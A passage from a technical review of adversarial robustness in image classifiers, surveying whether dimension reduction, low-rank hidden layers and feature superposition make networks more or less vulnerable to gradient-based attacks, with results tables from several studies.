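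Weaker tests can make dimension reduction look much better. *The Dimension Effect on Adversarial Learning Phenomena* (Leibovitz, 2020) tested several kinds of preprocessing against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. On INTEL, whose images are larger than CIFAR-10's, the original network's accuracy was 25.4% at a budget of 0.07. Principal components raised it to 53.9%, and reducing each image to 20 colours raised it to 60.5%. But a one-step attack had also made the Variational Information Bottleneck look robust. Choosing the nearest of 20 colours is also a discrete step, so gradients through it are of little use to an attacker. Reducing the colours also leaves the number of pixels unchanged.

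### Limiting the attacker to a subspace

Another kind of experiment leaves the image and the network unchanged but restricts the attacker to some directions. An attacker can face this restriction in practice when a system combines several sensors and the attacker controls only one. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, drew a new random subspace for each image and ran PGD inside it. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

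The attacker's success depended almost entirely on a single quantity,

ε · (v/d)^(1/q),

where v is the dimension of the subspace and d is the input dimension. The exponent depends on the norm: q is 1 for the max norm and 2 for the Euclidean norm. The next table shows how much larger the budget has to be to keep the success rate the same.

| Share of input dimensions available | Max-norm budget | Euclidean budget |
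|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 10% | 10× | 3.2× |
| 1% | 100× | 10× |

Godfrey and colleagues derive the rule from a linear classifier with weights w. With a max-norm budget of ε, an attacker who can change only some pixels can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of |w| over those pixels. For a random tenth of the pixels, that sum is on average a tenth of the sum over all pixels. With a Euclidean budget, the largest shift is ε times the square root of the sum of w² over the changed pixels, so a tenth of the pixels gives about √0.1, or 32%, of the full effect.

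The rule works less well for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. In the linear case, the best attack puts all of the allowed change into the available pixel with the largest weight, so its success depends on whether the random subset includes a very sensitive pixel.

Attack success fell substantially only when the attacker could use less than about 10% of the dimensions. This is probably because undefended networks fail at very small budgets, so an attacker needs only a small share of the available directions. At ε = 8/255 in the max norm, access to a tenth of the pixels is roughly equivalent to a budget of 0.8/255 on all of them.

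Applying the same rule to an encoder would be optimistic. By that rule, keeping 25 random directions out of 784 should force an attacker to use a perturbation √(784/25), or 5.6, times as long in Euclidean norm. Carlini and Wagner measured an increase of less than a factor of 3 for the fully connected network and none for the convolutional one, though they used principal components rather than random directions and retrained the networks on the projected data. Godfrey and colleagues themselves note that an attacker could probably do better in a carefully chosen subspace. An encoder is likely to keep the directions that matter most to the classifier, which are also useful to an attacker.

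The experiments also bear on whether geometry or network behaviour explains the effect of dimension. Godfrey and colleagues read the analysis by Shafahi and colleagues as predicting that attack success under a Euclidean budget should depend only on ε, not on v. The measured curves did depend on v, as the linear model predicts. Godfrey and colleagues do not call this a contradiction, because the earlier analysis is a chain of inequalities rather than an exact formula. They take the close fit to the linear model as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly around each image.

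### Low-rank hidden layers

A representation with thousands of coordinates can lie close to a subspace of only a few dimensions. The dimension of that subspace is the representation's rank. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) trained networks to produce low-rank representations without narrowing any layer. They attached a matrix of limited rank to a hidden layer and penalised the difference between the layer's output and its projection through this matrix. A second penalty stopped the network from minimising the first by shrinking the layer's output to zero. They removed the matrix after training.

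The experiments used CIFAR-10, with no adversarial training and with 20-step PGD as the attack. The one-layer version applied the penalty to the layer before the classifier head, and the two-layer version also applied it before the last block of the network. The transferred attacks tested the low-rank network on adversarial images created against an ordinary network.

| Network | Low-rank layers | Direct attack, 8/255 | Direct attack, 20/255 | Transferred attack, 8/255 | Transferred attack, 20/255 |
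|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 31.0% | 4.5% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | One | 78.5% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 26.7% | 2.3% | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | One | 31.3% | 15.7% | 60.8% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Two | 37.6% | 23.6% | 62.5% | 25.8% |

The 78.5% robust accuracy for ResNet-50 almost certainly results from gradient obfuscation. Images designed to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 56.8%, and raising the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 20/255 hardly helped the direct attack. Athalye and colleagues list both as warning signs. At 20/255, the robust accuracy is at most 20.6%, not 76.6%.

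The direct attack does more damage than the transferred one on ResNet-18, so these results do not have this problem. The gain at 8/255 is 5 points with one low-rank layer and 11 with two. But the attack left the undefended network with 26.7% accuracy, while Wang and colleagues reduced an undefended ResNet-18 to 8.57% with the same number of PGD steps at the same budget. A stronger attack might therefore remove much of the gain.

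Sanyal and colleagues also tested an explicit bottleneck, a linear layer with the same rank limit in the same position. The network with this layer was no more robust than the ordinary network and sometimes less so, whereas the regularised networks needed about twice as much distortion before half of their predictions were wrong. Low rank alone therefore cannot explain the gain. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that an explicit bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training, before the layer has learned which directions to keep. They also report that projecting a trained network's representation onto fewer dimensions does not make the network robust.

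Another of their measurements helps explain why a bottleneck near the output may change so little. Even in the ordinary network, the representation before the classifier head had an effective rank of only about 10, despite having hundreds or thousands of coordinates. In the low-rank networks trained with the regulariser, an adversarial perturbation moved the representation less relative to its length. This fits the margin and stretching condition better than an explanation based on the number of dimensions. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attack may have failed to find the perturbations that would have moved the representation most.

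Compression can also make a network more sensitive. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, 2025) analyses networks that rely mostly on a few neurons or directions. This structure can create a few highly sensitive directions in the representation, which an attacker can exploit. The vulnerability persisted under adversarial training.

Suppose a linear layer scales 100 perpendicular directions by a factor of 0.1 each. The squares of these factors add up to 1. If the layer instead uses only four directions and the sum of squares stays the same, each factor is 0.5. The layer now ignores 96 directions, but its largest scaling factor L is five times as large. A bottleneck improves robustness only if the margins grow enough to compensate or if training keeps L down.

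### Features that share too few dimensions

A narrow layer may also have too few dimensions for everything the network has to represent. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in latent space. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 coordinates.

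In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on an artificial task. Each input contains numbers that each count as evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear encoder compresses the input to m coordinates, and a linear head computes a score for each class. Because a fixed rule determines the label, they could check whether an attack had changed the correct label as well as the prediction.

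Suppose there are eight classes with one input number each, and the encoder represents them in two dimensions as eight arrows of length 1, spaced 45 degrees apart. An input with evidence of 1 for the first class and 0 for the others lands on the tip of the first arrow. The boundary with the next class is sin(22.5°) ≈ 0.38 away. The encoder stretches distances by a factor of √(8/2) = 2, because eight inputs feed into two coordinates, so an attacker needs a perturbation of only 0.38/2 ≈ 0.19.

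With eight latent dimensions, the arrows can all be at right angles. The boundary is then 0.71 away and the encoder does not stretch distances, so the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.71. A change of that size also makes the evidence for the two classes equal, so the correct answer is about to change too. The narrow layer has a smaller margin and a larger L.

The trained networks showed the same pattern. The table gives their robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.2.

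| Latent dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes also rises along each row, which could make the task harder for other reasons. But the wider layer was also more robust when compared between rows. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with two dimensions and eight classes, and 87.2% with five dimensions and ten classes. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

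This is the reverse of premise 3, but it applies only when the classes are crowded into too few dimensions. In neural collapse, ten equally spaced class averages need only nine dimensions, so a CIFAR-10 network with a 64-dimensional latent space has more than enough for its class directions. The network may still need many other features to tell the classes apart, and its earlier layers can also be crowded.

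The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck before the head of a vision transformer and compared how an attack changed the scores of all the classes with how much the head's class directions overlapped. On CIFAR-10, the two patterns matched more closely when the bottleneck was narrower, with a correlation of 0.89 for two latent dimensions and 0.16 for ten. The correlation does not measure how large a perturbation the attacker needs, so it does not show that the narrow networks were less robust. The narrowest network also classified clean images much less accurately (58.7% compared with 89.3%).

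A similar pattern appeared without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the effective dimension of the representation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora (2026) adds that the formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition is the cause, because it holds for any linear encoder and head, including those whose features are all at right angles.

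Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, changed the amount of superposition without changing the width of the layer. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When most features are zero in each input, the network can represent more of them because they rarely interfere. Making the features rarer therefore increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary networks as in the adversarially trained ones.

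Vulnerability depended on how the network arranged its features as well as on the number of features per dimension. It dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, even though this is a form of superposition. The robust networks were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a representation down into individual features, on ResNet-18s with different levels of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the representations of the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. But reconstruction error is only an indirect measure of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network to test whether the network's robustness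 changed.
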